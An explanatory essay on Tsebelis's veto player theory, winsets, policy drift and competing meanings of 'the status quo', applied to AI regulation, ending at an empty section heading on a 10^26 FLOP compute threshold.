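# Veto player theory and what counts as the status quo in AI policy

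## Veto players, winsets and policy stability

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed veto player theory in the 1990s to compare when governments with very different constitutions can change policy. Its central claim is that a status quo becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree and as their positions grow further apart. New law on artificial intelligence usually needs several actors to agree. In the United States, a federal statute has to pass both chambers of Congress and normally needs the president's signature. A European Union law needs the agreement of the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament, and usually the European Commission as well. When these actors disagree, the law stays the same, but companies continue to train larger AI models and sell them to more people. The status quo could therefore mean either the unchanged law or the continuing growth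 of the technology. Analysts have to specify which they mean before they apply the theory, because all its results depend on that choice.

### Who counts as a veto player

A veto player is an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, introduced the term and distinguished two kinds. Constitutions create institutional veto players, such as the House, the Senate and the president in the United States. Party politics creates partisan veto players, such as the parties in a coalition government, any of which can block a bill. Counting veto players groups countries differently from the usual classifications by regime type or party system. Italy and the United States differ in both, but Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, groups them together because they have many veto players, and contrasts them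 with Greece and the United Kingdom, which have one each.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives a procedure for counting veto players. The analyst starts with the actors that the constitution names. Where one stable majority controls a chamber, the parties in that majority replace the chamber in the count. The analyst then removes any player whose preferences lie among those of the others, for a reason that the example below explains. A parliament in which any majority might form on any bill is a single collective veto player, because no party in it is indispensable. If three of its parties form a lasting coalition, it contains three veto players, and the law becomes harder to change.

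Some political scientists count only the places in a constitution where a bill can fail, which they call veto points, and ignore what the actors at those points want. Jahn (2013) objected in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics* that such a count cannot capture when anyone will use a veto. The French president, for example, can refuse to sign a government ordinance, but this power changes nothing when he and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. When a right-wing majority tried to legislate by ordinance under President Mitterrand, he refused to sign. The majority then took the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws. Tsebelis points out that this removed one veto player from the process.

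Veto player approaches share the premise that an actor with veto power will use it to further her interests (Ganghof 2003). In its pure form, the theory also assumes complete information and strictly ideological behaviour (Ganghof and Schulze, *Institutionen und Vetospieler*). Every actor has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and tries to bring the law as close to it as possible. Tsebelis deliberately leaves out bargains across issues, because once players can trade favours, almost any outcome becomes acceptable to them. The model therefore doesn't cover a senator who accepts an AI bill she dislikes in return for a farm subsidy, which is a real limitation because legislators do make such trades.

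### The winset and the unanimity core

The winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. It is easy to find when policies lie on a single line, because each player prefers whatever is closer to its ideal point. A player therefore prefers every policy between the status quo and the status quo's mirror image on the other side of that point. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, uses this rule to work out how presidents and legislatures bargain over bills, and it applies to any set of veto players.

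This example places AI policy on a scale from 0, no binding limits on AI, to 10, a halt to its development. Current law is at 1, and three veto players have ideal points at 2, 4 and 7. The numbers are invented and a single scale is a crude picture of AI policy, but they are enough to show how the parts of the theory relate to each other. The table lists each player's preferences, along with those of a fourth player introduced later.

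| Ideal point | Mirror image of the status quo | Policies the player prefers to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | between 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 7 | between 1 and 7 |
| 7 | 13, beyond the end of the scale | everything above 1 |
| 0.5 (added later) | 0 | between 0 and 1 |

The first three ranges overlap between 1 and 3, and that overlap is the winset. All three players want tighter limits than the current law sets, one of them far tighter, but nothing stricter than 3 can pass because the player at 2 would rather keep the law at 1.

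The unanimity core is the set of policies that cannot change without making at least one veto player worse off. Here it runs from 2 to 7. If the law stood at 5, the player at 7 would block any loosening, and the players at 2 and 4 would block any tightening. Yataganas and Tsebelis (2005), in *The Treaty of Nice, the Convention Draft and the Constitution for Europe*, treat core and winset as two measures of the same thing. When the core of one set of players contains the core of another, the winset of the first lies inside the winset of the second, wherever the status quo is.

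If the player at 4 is removed, the winset still runs from 1 to 3 and the core from 2 to 7. This is an example of absorption, in which an added veto player changes nothing because its ideal point lies among those of the others. The players at 2 and 7 absorb the one at 4, and would absorb any others between them. The limit at 3 comes entirely from the player at 2, but the player at 7 would constrain change if the law stood at 9. It would then block cuts below 5 that the other two would accept, while the player at 4 would still make no difference. Tsebelis proves that absorption holds in any number of dimensions. Jahn gives an example in which five players want social spending of 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 percent of national income. The middle three are absorbed, and only the distance from 31 to 35 matters.

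The final case adds a player at 0.5, who prefers policies between 0 and 1. The others agree only on policies between 1 and 3, so the ranges don't overlap and the winset is empty. The core now runs from 0.5 to 7 and includes the status quo. The new player can't get a looser law, because the other three won't agree to one, but it can keep the law at 1. Counting veto players can therefore be badly misleading, because adding many players between 2 and 7 would have had no effect, while adding one at 0.5 prevents any change.

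### Number, distance and cohesion

Tsebelis defines policy stability as the difficulty of moving significantly away from the status quo. He measures it by the size of the winset, for several reasons. A large winset contains more proposals that could defeat the status quo, so one of them is more likely to also satisfy some outside constraint. If the winset is small, any change must be small too, and the players may not bother if changing a law takes time and effort. He then derives how stability depends on three properties of the veto players.

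The most basic factor in policy stability is the number of veto players. Any policy that four players all prefer to the status quo is also preferred by any three of them, so the larger group's winset always lies within the smaller group's. Adding a veto player can therefore never make change easier, though it may have no effect if the existing players absorb it. Tsebelis illustrates this with the European Union. For years an informal understanding, the Luxembourg compromise, had given every government in the Council a veto in practice. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The example fits the theory, but the governments that signed the Act had also just agreed that they wanted a single market, so the voting rule was probably not the only cause.

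Moving two players further apart along a line likewise shrinks the winset or leaves it the same. In the example, shifting the player at 2 down to 1.5 cuts the winset from 1–3 to 1–2. Shifting the player at 7 up to 9 has no effect on a law that stands at 1, but it lengthens the core. The original three players could have relaxed a law at 8 to anything above 6, but after this shift they could not change it.

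Policy stability also depends on cohesion, the similarity of views within a collective veto player. A chamber whose members disagree can form different majorities for different bills, so it can accept a wider range of changes than an individual can. Tsebelis models this effect with the yolk, a concept from the mathematics of voting. On a plane with two policy dimensions, a median line is a straight line with a majority of members on it or to its left and a majority on it or to its right. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If its radius is *r* and the status quo lies at distance *d* from its centre, then every policy that some majority prefers to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A perfectly united chamber has *r* = 0 and behaves like one person. As the members spread out and *r* grows, the area that holds the winset grows too, so under simple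 majority rule an internally divided chamber makes policy less stable. With only one policy dimension, the effect disappears because, as Miller explains, the median member's preferences stand for those of the whole chamber.

Under a qualified majority rule, cohesion has the opposite effect. A proposal then has to win over members further from the centre, which is easier when members' positions are closer together, so Tsebelis finds that more cohesion enlarges the winset. This applies to some of the bodies that matter most for AI legislation. The Council of the European Union decides by qualified majority. The United States Senate formally decides by simple majority, but ending a filibuster, the tactic of holding up a bill by prolonged debate, takes three fifths of its members. In Yataganas and Tsebelis's analysis, a higher threshold in the Council enlarges the core of the whole system and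 moves any compromise with the Parliament towards the Council's position.

Tsebelis notes that having many veto players who are far apart is sufficient for high policy stability but not necessary. A lone ruler whose ideal point is 1 will keep the law at 1 until she changes her mind or someone replaces her, and then the law can move the next day. Years without change to an AI law are therefore weak evidence of a blockage on their own. The veto players may have been unable to agree on anything better, or they may have been content with the law.

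### Who makes the proposal

The winset usually contains several policies that could pass. Which one becomes law depends on the agenda setter, who makes a proposal that the others can only accept or reject. In the three-player example, a proposer at 2 would propose 2, and it would pass. A proposer at 4 or 7 would propose a policy as close to 3 as the player at 2 would accept. Control of the agenda therefore changes the outcome by at most one point on the scale here, and it would make no difference if the winset were empty. Tsebelis states more generally that who proposes matters less as policy stability increases. He also argues that the names of political systems are misleading, because the legislature puts a finished bill before the president in presidential systems, while the government controls what parliament votes on in parliamentary systems.

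The proposer also has to anticipate vetoes. Miller compares strategic actors, who do this, with sincere ones, who propose what they like best. A sincere proposer at 7 would offer 7. The player at 2 would veto it, and the law would remain at 1, even though all three players prefer 2 to 1. A failed bill therefore does not show that agreement was impossible, because the proposer may have misjudged what the others would accept.

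Courts and government agencies also matter because they interpret the laws that legislatures pass. Yataganas and Tsebelis model the interpreter as moving first, and the veto players can then overrule the interpretation only if they agree on a replacement. Any interpretation inside the unanimity core survives. With the core at 2 to 7, an agency could read an AI statute strictly enough to put policy at 6 or loosely enough to put it at 3, and the legislature could not undo either. An agency that prefers 9 would settle for 7, the nearest point the legislature could not overturn. The veto players' disagreement thus protects the agency's latest decision, which may differ considerably from what the legislators intended when they passed the statute.

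### Two readings of the status quo

None of these results concerns the direction of policy. Jahn stresses this point, and Tsebelis illustrates it with budget deficits. He expects governments with many veto players to keep whatever deficits they are used to, high in Italy and low in Switzerland, whereas other scholars had argued that such governments run larger deficits. For the same reason, he declines to call policy stability good or bad. People will want institutions that protect the status quo if they like it and institutions that can act quickly if they don't.

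How far policy can change therefore depends heavily on where the status quo lies. If the veto players are at 2, 4 and 7, they can agree on anything up to 4 when the status quo is 0, but only up to 3 when it is 1, and on no change at all when it is 2. The same actors with the same preferences can thus look flexible or deadlocked, and even a widely spread group can make a large change if the status quo is far enough outside its core.

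For AI, the starting point is open to dispute because of how the technology develops. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its output fits a very large body of data. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Models trained with more compute and data have tended to be more capable. Scaling is the practice of increasing these inputs from one generation of models to the next, and it does not require a vote in any legislature.

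Tsebelis built his theory for legislation, so applying it to AI policy requires inferring what counts as the status quo. (He notes that "default outcome", meaning what happens if no proposal is adopted, would be a more exact term.) The status quo could be the legal baseline, which consists of the binding rules on frontier AI now in force and those already enacted to take effect later. Disagreement among veto players then preserves a set of legal duties and permissions. The status quo could instead be the scaling trajectory, the path of growing training compute, capability and deployment that continues if no one acts to alter it. In that case, disagreement preserves a course of change, and the AI systems in use at the end of a deadlock may be very different from those in use when it began.

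## What "the status quo" can refer to

People use "status quo" to mean at least five things, which often but not always coincide. To illustrate the differences, suppose a country pays state pensions from the age of 65, and its parliament has already voted to raise the age to 67 in 2035. The pension fund holds 500 billion and pays out 20 billion more each year than it collects. The governing parties are now negotiating a further reform.

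The law in force is the rules that bind people today, here a pension age of 65. Enacted law that has yet to take effect, here the rise to 67, will bind people from its start date without a further vote. The present state of the world is the conditions at this moment, such as the 500 billion in the fund. The path the world follows if no one acts is how those conditions will change, here a fund that shrinks by 20 billion a year and more slowly after 2035. The default outcome is what happens if the talks fail. In this example it combines today's pension age, the scheduled rise and the shrinking fund. If an existing statute required the fund's managers to cut all pensions by a tenth whenever parliament missed a deadline for reform, the default would instead be a cut that perhaps none of the negotiators wants.

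For AI, the legal baseline is the law in force plus enacted law that has yet to take effect, and the scaling trajectory is a path. The default outcome has a different role in the theory from the other four, because it is what each veto player compares a proposal with. It can be described in terms of the law, the state of the world or the path. An analyst therefore has to work out what would happen if the players failed to agree, and which features of that result they care about.

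### How Tsebelis uses the term

In the introduction to his 2002 book, Tsebelis writes of changing the "(legislative) status quo", which suggests the law in force. He grants in a footnote that "default outcome" would be more exact, but he keeps "status quo" because the default is normally the existing law. Some parliaments have a formal rule to that effect, and others often hold a final vote between the bill and the status quo without one. He cites Herbert Döring's study of 541 bills in 18 Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, in which parliaments held such a vote 73 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the rules or a separate vote settled the default, but a majority that foresaw a result worse than the existing law could abandon the bill first.

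This defence works for laws that continue until someone amends them. It does not cover laws with an expiry date, and it leaves open what happens when conditions change under an unchanged law.

Tsebelis uses the term more loosely in his 2000 article. He describes the status quo as the previous policy outcome and adds that analysts cannot always identify it in advance. For example, a new law on health and safety at work might cover mental health care, the burden of proof after accidents, compensation, and leave for pregnant women. Different governments may have dealt with each of these in separate laws, so the relevant status quo depends on what the new bill contains. He also suggests that a presidential regime may fall because it cannot adapt to "sudden changes of the status quo". A law that nobody can amend does not change suddenly, so the term must refer here to conditions in the world,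 such as the state of the economy after a shock.

The looseness matters because legislators want laws for their results. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, separates preferences over policies from preferences over outcomes such as economic growth, and criticises Tsebelis for conflating them. His main example is the American tax reform of 1986, after which other rich countries also cut their tax rates on companies and top earners. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof's explanation is that finance ministers had come to expect different results from the same rates. The outcome of keeping the existing tax laws had changed, even though the laws themselves had not yet changed.

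### Why the result depends on the default

It is important to identify the default correctly because a proposer can exploit a bad one. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how with a model of local budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a spending level, and voters accept or reject it in a referendum. The official wants the largest budget that can pass. If voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a level that the law fixes in advance and the official cannot change, such as zero or last year's budget.

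Suppose one resident's vote decides the outcome. Her ideal budget is 100, and she dislikes a shortfall as much as an equal excess. The largest budget she will accept is therefore as far above 100 as the default is below it, or 200 minus the default. The numbers are illustrative, and Romer and Rosenthal's results do not require this symmetry.

| Default if she votes no | Budget the official obtains |
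|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 160 |
| 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 130 | 130 |

Lowering the default from 80 to 40 raises the final budget from 120 to 160, although the voter, the official and the voting rule are the same. When the default is 130, the voter would like a cut, but only the official can make proposals, and he has no reason to offer one. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that when the default is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that the voters approve.

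They conclude from this that a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. In the example, an official who can spend 80 without a vote ends up with 120. One who needs approval for every penny ends up with 200, because voting no would mean having no schools.

The default in the model can also be a physical condition. In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and voters have to approve the cost. If they refuse, they keep the old bridge. The worse its condition, the more they will pay for a new one, and below a certain quality they approve a sum they all think is too high. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, if the bridge is worth replacing, the best size for the new one doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. The law is the same in every version of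 this example, but the department has more bargaining power when the old bridge is in worse condition, and it would gain more by waiting if the bridge kept deteriorating.

Proposers can probably extract less in practice than the model predicts. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) point out that the model assumes complete information and a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and argue that many applications require relaxing both assumptions. An official who does not know exactly what voters will accept may ask for less to be safe, or ask for too much and end up with the default. Voters who expect a second, lower proposal also have a reason to reject the first.

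Parties may also refuse small gains for electoral reasons. Ganghof describes this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the largest distance from its ideal that a party will accept divided by the distance of the status quo from that ideal. The ratio is one in the simple model, but it can fall below one for an opposition party that loses votes by helping the government get things done. If such a party had an ideal of 100 and a ratio of 0.6, it would accept at most 112 when the status quo was 80, and at most 136 when the status quo was 40. The worse status quo would still help the proposer, but by 24 instead of the 40 in the simple model.

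### A minimum wage in money or in purchasing power

Two hypothetical countries each have a minimum wage of 10 an hour, and prices in both rise by 3 percent a year. One country's law fixes the wage at 10, while the other's indexes it to prices, so that it rises automatically as they do. Veto players in both countries then block every amendment for ten years. The fixed wage is still 10, but it buys only what 7.44 bought at the start. The indexed wage has risen to 13.44 and buys as much as before. The vetoes have preserved the wage's amount in the first country and its purchasing power in the second. The fixed wage is an example of policy drift, in which a policy's effects change because its rules stay the same while circumstances change.

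Indexing keeps the minimum wage constant only relative to prices. If average pay grows 2 percent a year faster than prices, the indexed minimum wage falls by about 18 percent relative to average pay over the same decade. Parliament could also have written later increases to 11 and 12 into the original law. A veto on amendments would then preserve those increases, and an employer who disliked them would need a new law to stop them.

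The two versions also lead to different bargaining. Suppose a labour party and a business party both have to agree to any change. In first-year prices, the labour party wants a minimum wage worth 12 and the business party wants one worth 9. A wage worth 10 lies between these ideal points, so one party would veto any change. In the country with the fixed wage, its value falls below 9 within four years, and both parties then prefer an increase. By the end of the decade, they could agree on any increase that brings its value to at most 10.56. In the indexed country, they remain deadlocked at 10.

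The text of the fixed-wage law and the aims of the two parties were the same throughout. An analyst who took the text to be the status quo would have predicted ten years of deadlock, whereas one who looked at purchasing power would have expected a new law. (The example assumes that the parties consider only the wage's current value. A business party that looked further ahead might hold out, because every year of delay makes the default cheaper for employers.)

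### Budgets that lapse or roll over

When a budget lapses at the end of the year, the government has no authority to keep spending unless the legislature passes a new one. Under a rollover rule, last year's sums continue. On the last day of the year, the law in force and the schools, roads and staff it funds may be identical in both systems. If a veto player then blocks the new budget, however, the programmes continue only under the rollover rule. Where budgets lapse, a veto preserves the rule that spending needs new approval but ends the spending itself.

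This difference qualifies Tsebelis's prediction that budgets in countries with many veto players will change less in composition and run more on "automatic pilot". The prediction requires a rule that continues funding when the veto players cannot agree. His example is a country where the previous year's amounts apply again if parliament has not voted a budget, and he treats those amounts as the status quo for the new year. Without such a rule, disagreement among many veto players could change spending more abruptly than any bill they would have passed.

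Politicians sometimes propose lapsing budgets to control spending. In 1976, a bill in the United States Congress would have required federal programmes to be reviewed from zero and reauthorised at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal doubted that this would restrain agencies. If a majority in Congress could not tolerate the end of a programme, the agency that ran it could use the threat of a zero budget to obtain more than it would if the existing budget continued by default. They expected the problem to be worst when committees had too many reviews to draft alternatives of their own. Their argument applies only to programmes that most legislators want to keep, because one with few supporters would end.

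Oregon later provided a test. In the 1970s, its school districts could levy a certain amount each year without asking the voters and needed a referendum for anything above it. Romer and Rosenthal give a simplified formula for that amount,

E = BASE × 1.06^(*t* − 1916),

where BASE reflects what the district spent in 1916 and *t* is the current year. The default was thus itself a path. The same legal rule produced an amount that grew by 6 percent a year and doubled about every twelve years. A district with a base of zero, however, stayed at zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with low bases would spend more than those with high ones, because their voters faced a worse alternative.

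In 1987 the state introduced a safety net that let districts keep at least the previous year's spending if voters said no. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, compares elections from 1987 to 1990 with earlier ones, when the default was often zero or very low. It finds that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the default. The finding comes from one state and one kind of budget, but the rule change makes it better evidence than a comparison of places that differ in many other ways. The safety net guaranteed the previous year's spending in money terms, so if voters kept rejecting proposals, it would have protected less and less teaching as prices rose, much like the fixed minimum wage.

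### Tax cuts with an expiry date

The American tax cuts of the early 2000s show most clearly how the law in force can differ from the default. Their Republican sponsors expected opponents to filibuster them in the Senate, so they used reconciliation, a budget procedure that a filibuster cannot block. They also wrote expiry dates into the cuts. In the summer of 2010, tax rates were still low, but they would rise at the start of 2011 unless Congress passed a new law. A veto on new legislation would therefore have let the scheduled increase take effect and ended the rates that people were paying.

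Political scientists disagreed about whom this arrangement favoured. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Off Center* that the expiry dates would help the tax-cutters, because wealthy taxpayers would get used to the cuts and press hard to extend them. Politicians would then have to choose between taking away a benefit and accepting 4 trillion dollars in lost revenue and extra debt service. Farrell (2010), in *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift*, replied that veto points worked against the tax-cutters. They now needed a new law to keep the lower rates, and their opponents only had to block it. He thought Republicans might have done better to pass smaller, permanent cuts, because anyone who wanted to repeal them would have had to pass a law.

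The two arguments use "the status quo" to mean different things. Hacker and Pierson mean the present state of affairs, in which taxpayers defend the tax bills they are used to, while Farrell means the default that legislators start from, the higher rates that would follow if they did nothing. Both forces can operate at once, and the outcome supports part of each argument. Congress extended all the cuts for two years in December 2010. In January 2013 it made most of them permanent but let rates rise on the highest incomes. The pressure to extend was strong, as Hacker and Pierson had expected, but the expiry date gave opponents of the cuts for top earners a bargaining position they would not have had under a permanent law.

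An AI law with a later start date has the same structure, except that the scheduled change is usually a new duty on developers. Opponents of the duty need a new law before that date, while a veto player who supports the duty only has to wait.

### Deficits as a preserved rate of change

Tsebelis expects veto players in Italy and Switzerland to preserve the deficits they are used to, which means preserving a rate of change. A deficit is the amount by which a government's yearly spending exceeds its revenue, and the government borrows to cover it. Keeping the deficit constant therefore adds the same amount to the debt every year. A government that owes 1,000 billion and runs a constant deficit of 50 billion a year will owe 1,500 billion after a decade. With a deficit of 5 billion a year, it would owe 1,050 billion.

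Even the deficit can change while the laws on tax and spending stay the same. Suppose that the 50 billion deficit consists of 40 billion in interest (4 percent of the debt) and a 10 billion gap between revenue and all other spending. If veto players keep that gap at 10 billion, the debt and the interest on it still grow. After ten years the government owes about 1,600 billion, and its annual deficit has risen to 74 billion. Keeping the deficit at 50 billion would require higher taxes or lower spending, and keeping the debt at 1,000 billion would require the government to stop borrowing. Saying that veto players preserve the status quo in this country could therefore mean that they keep the budget laws, the deficit or the debt constant.

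Whether a preserved deficit leads to trouble also depends on how fast national income grows. If a government borrows 3 percent of national income every year and that income grows by 5 percent a year in money terms, its debt levels off at 63 percent of income, even though the amount it owes keeps rising. If income grew by only 2 percent a year, the same deficit would lead to a debt of 153 percent of income.

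Some evidence supports the inertia that Tsebelis describes. *Public Spending, Public Deficits, and Government Coalitions* compares 33 parliamentary democracies between 1972 and 2000 and finds that coalition governments tend to keep public spending as it is. Single-party governments more readily raise or cut spending in response to the current fiscal situation. Coalitions thus tend to keep policy stable, but their finances can still improve or deteriorate while the parties disagree.

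The scaling trajectory resembles a preserved deficit, but only imperfectly. Governments run deficits through budgets that veto players approve, whereas private companies make most decisions about how large a model to train. A veto on new AI legislation preserves the companies' freedom to make those decisions. Growth then continues only as long as they have the money, the chips and a reason to continue.

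## How a fixed law comes to have different effects

The idea of policy drift came out of a debate about the American welfare state. By the early 2000s, most scholars agreed that social programmes in rich countries had survived decades of political attack with their main rules largely unchanged. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, accepted that most American programmes had resisted cuts but argued that they protected people less than before. Jobs had become less secure and more families had only one parent, while the programmes still assumed a male breadwinner in steady work. He defined drift as a change in a policy's operation or effects without a significant change in its structure.

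One of Hacker's examples is a 1974 pension law. A clause that few people noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly, and companies then rushed to set up such plans. State governments were increasingly leading attempts to widen health coverage, and the clause increasingly blocked them. Employers got this result without a new law. They only had to stop Congress from revising the old one, which Hacker says they did fairly easily.

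Hacker drew on Tsebelis to explain why Congress passed so few large reforms in the 1980s and 1990s, but he did not conclude that social policy had stayed the same. Hacker and Pierson make the same point in arguing against the view that gridlock is a useful check on the parties. They write that even if Congress can't pass new laws, "things don't stay the same".

### What makes a rule prone to drift

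*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) argues that drift depends on how sensitive a rule's effects are to its context, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily someone can block an update. The American minimum wage is prone to drift on all three counts. Its real value falls as prices rise, the law does not index it to inflation, and either chamber of Congress or the president can block a bill to raise it.

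Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, conclude from earlier research that drift is most likely where parties are polarised, veto points are numerous and provisions for automatic updating are weak. Polarisation roughly corresponds to the distance between veto players, and the number of veto points to the number of veto players. The conditions under which Tsebelis expects the law to be stable are therefore also conditions under which its effects are likely to change.

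Definitions of drift differ on whether it must be deliberate. In Hacker's original account, drift could be inadvertent. The 2015 definition covers only rules that someone deliberately keeps in place while their context changes. Galvin and Hacker use the term more broadly, to include cases where policymakers fail to update a law because they lack a large enough coalition or have other priorities. The broad definition is easier to apply, since a fixed wage loses value whatever anyone intends. But drift in this sense is not by itself evidence that a veto player caused the change.

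Most research on drift concerns fixed numbers. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023), a study of how drifting rules fare in American courts, extends this research to fixed categories. Independent contractors, for example, have no right to unemployment benefits in the United States. As app-based work has grown, the same definition of an employee has left more people without protection. Contractors make up as much as 15 percent of all workers in recent surveys. Lawmakers can foresee some inflation and population growth, which erode most fixed numbers, but they find it much harder to predict the technological and social changes that alter who belongs to a category.

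### Drift and conversion

Precise wording makes a rule more prone to drift, because officials and judges have little room to adapt it. Vaguer wording allows conversion, in which political actors redirect a rule towards purposes it was not meant to serve. Hacker and his co-authors give the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade". Corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising also restrained trade, and so turned the Act against unions. The text stayed the same, as in drift, but the courts had to reinterpret it.

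Hacker predicts that the way a policy changes will depend on how hard it is to amend and to reinterpret. He expects drift when both are hard, and conversion when a law is hard to amend but leaves discretion to the people who apply it. Legislators who can pass new laws but cannot dismantle a popular old one tend to put a new programme beside it, which political scientists call layering. Congress did this when it created tax relief for private retirement accounts alongside the public pension. Hacker expects open reform or repeal mainly where a policy is easy both to amend and to reinterpret.

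Drift continues as long as nobody acts, while conversion requires a court, an agency or some other body to apply the rule differently. The two can be hard to separate in practice. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, criticise earlier research for lacking clear indicators to distinguish drift, conversion and layering, and propose observable signs of each.

### The federal minimum wage

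The federal minimum wage is the easiest case to measure. It rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and was still $7.25 in 2022. *Litigating Policy Drift* cites Economic Policy Institute figures showing that inflation had cut its value by 27.4 percent over that time. Congress would have had to raise the rate to about $9.99 to restore its 2009 value. The institute described the 2022 value as the lowest in 66 years, although Congress had raised the dollar amount many times in that period.

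Enforcement has drifted as well. The agency that enforces the minimum wage has as many investigators as it had in 1948 and six times the caseload. Indexing the minimum wage would preserve its legal value, but employers who violated it would still be less likely to face an investigation than in 1948.

### Four American policies compared

Galvin and Hacker ask how drift affects later politics. They compare four policies from the mid-twentieth century onwards, two chosen because drift narrowed their reach and two because drift widened it. One case of each type ended in major reform.

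| Policy | Change in effects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labour law (1935) | Union membership fell from about a third of all workers in the 1940s to 6.4 percent of private-sector workers in 2018 | No major revision since 1959 |
| Health care (1965) | The share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost 10 percentage points between 2000 and 2007 | Major reform in 2010 |
| Welfare for poor families (1935) | The number of families receiving aid grew fivefold between 1962 and 1995 | Replaced in 1996 |
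| Disability insurance (1956) | Recipients rose from 0.18 percent of the workforce in 1957 to 4.7 percent in 2016 | No major revision |

In all four cases, people who disliked the effects of drift looked for ways around the law. The federal labour statute prevents states from setting their own rules on most private-sector organising. Workers' advocates therefore pressed states for laws on pay and working conditions, and new groups formed to help workers whom unions did not reach. The new laws gave workers individual rights but little help in bargaining together. They also conflicted with the old system, because many union contracts send complaints to private arbitration and so deprive workers of their rights under state law.

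In health care, drift eventually hurt some of those who had gained from it. Small employers stopped offering insurance, and large ones began to pay claims themselves, so insurers lost business. Hospitals treated more patients who could not pay. As campaigns for public insurance grew, parts of the industry began to fear a more radical reform. In 2010 they worked with centre-left politicians on a moderate one. Galvin and Hacker note that drift can make change possible in this way even if no lawmaker's preferences change. Formal models of veto bargaining describe this process more exactly.

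Drift can also enlarge a programme, as the welfare case shows. Democrats held the House of Representatives from 1955 to 1995 and used their majority to prevent major cuts while the number of recipients grew. The rise in disability payments is less clearly drift. In 1984 Congress told the responsible agency to write new standards, and the agency then began to judge whether applicants could realistically work instead of relying almost entirely on medical measurements. At least part of the increase therefore came from a formal amendment and a new reading of the rules.

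The comparison makes it plausible that drift shapes later politics, but it cannot isolate drift's effect. The main cases are all well-known examples of large drift, and Galvin and Hacker look only briefly at a milder one, housing policy. Both reforms also followed elections that gave one party control of Congress, and Galvin and Hacker accept that many other causes were at work.

### Why drift suits those who gain from it

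A senator who wanted to cut the minimum wage by 27 percent would have needed a majority in both chambers, and her supporters would have had to vote for the cut publicly. Inflation reduced the wage's real value by the same amount in 13 years without a vote. To hold the senator responsible for that loss, voters would have to know about an increase that never passed and work out what they would have earned under it. Galvin and Hacker argue that this low visibility makes blocking attractive to politicians with unpopular aims. Drift also gives opponents of the original law the easier task, since they only have to prevent a new one.

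People who lose from drift can go to court, but they face obstacles there too. *Litigating Policy Drift* explains these using American disputes. Judges value the certainty of clear rules and are reluctant to update them. Plaintiffs have to prove that the defendant caused their injury, which is hard when the harm built up over decades. Legislators can also deny that they intended the harm. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld strict limits on federal funding for abortions, reasoning that the government need not remove obstacles it had not created, such as poverty. The study's cases were chosen to illustrate a wide range of legal questions, so they help explain how drifting rules survive but not how often they do.

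Courts sometimes correct drift, though slowly. In 1992, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that states could collect sales taxes only from companies with a physical presence in the state. As online shopping grew, the rule deprived states of a great deal of revenue, and the Court abandoned it in 2018. States with a sales tax responded by setting fixed thresholds, typically 100,000 dollars of sales or 200 transactions a year. As online trade kept growing, more small businesses passed 200 transactions, and South Dakota, the first state to adopt the 200-transaction threshold, repealed it in 2023.

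### When legislators are content with the result

A law's effects can also change because nobody in power objects. In 1934, Congress put a 200-dollar tax on machine guns and some other weapons. That would be more than 4,000 dollars in today's money, and it deterred most buyers. The tax was still 200 dollars in 2023, by which time inflation had greatly reduced its real value. Someone may have blocked an increase, but Congress may also have been content to rely on the other gun laws it had passed since. Hacker warns against assuming that welfare programmes should adjust to every new risk, or that every gap in them is deliberate. There is no neutral standard for when a law needs updating, and people who like its present effects will call it stable while others call it outdated.

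The clearest evidence of blocking is an update that failed despite majority support. In 1992 and 1994, bills to reform labour law had majorities in both houses of Congress, but opponents stopped them with a filibuster in the Senate. Veto players may instead be content with a law, meaning that they would enact it again today with its present effects. Contentment is harder to observe, but legislators may reveal it when they review a law and keep it, or when its former supporters no longer defend its original aim. Congress can also end drift when enough members dislike it. In 2002, it indexed the limit on individual campaign contributions to inflation, after the fixed $1,000 limit had lost more than two thirds of its value since 1976.

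The absence of any bill is weak evidence either way. Supporters of an update may not propose one they expect to lose, legislators have limited time, and many proposals die before a committee considers them. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, argue that drift is hard to study because inaction is so difficult to observe. They advise scholars to compare policy outcomes, examine how reforms against drift worked in practice, and consider the period a study covers. For instance, a history of American health insurance would describe drift without reform if it ended in 2009, but not if it ended a few years later.

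### A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP

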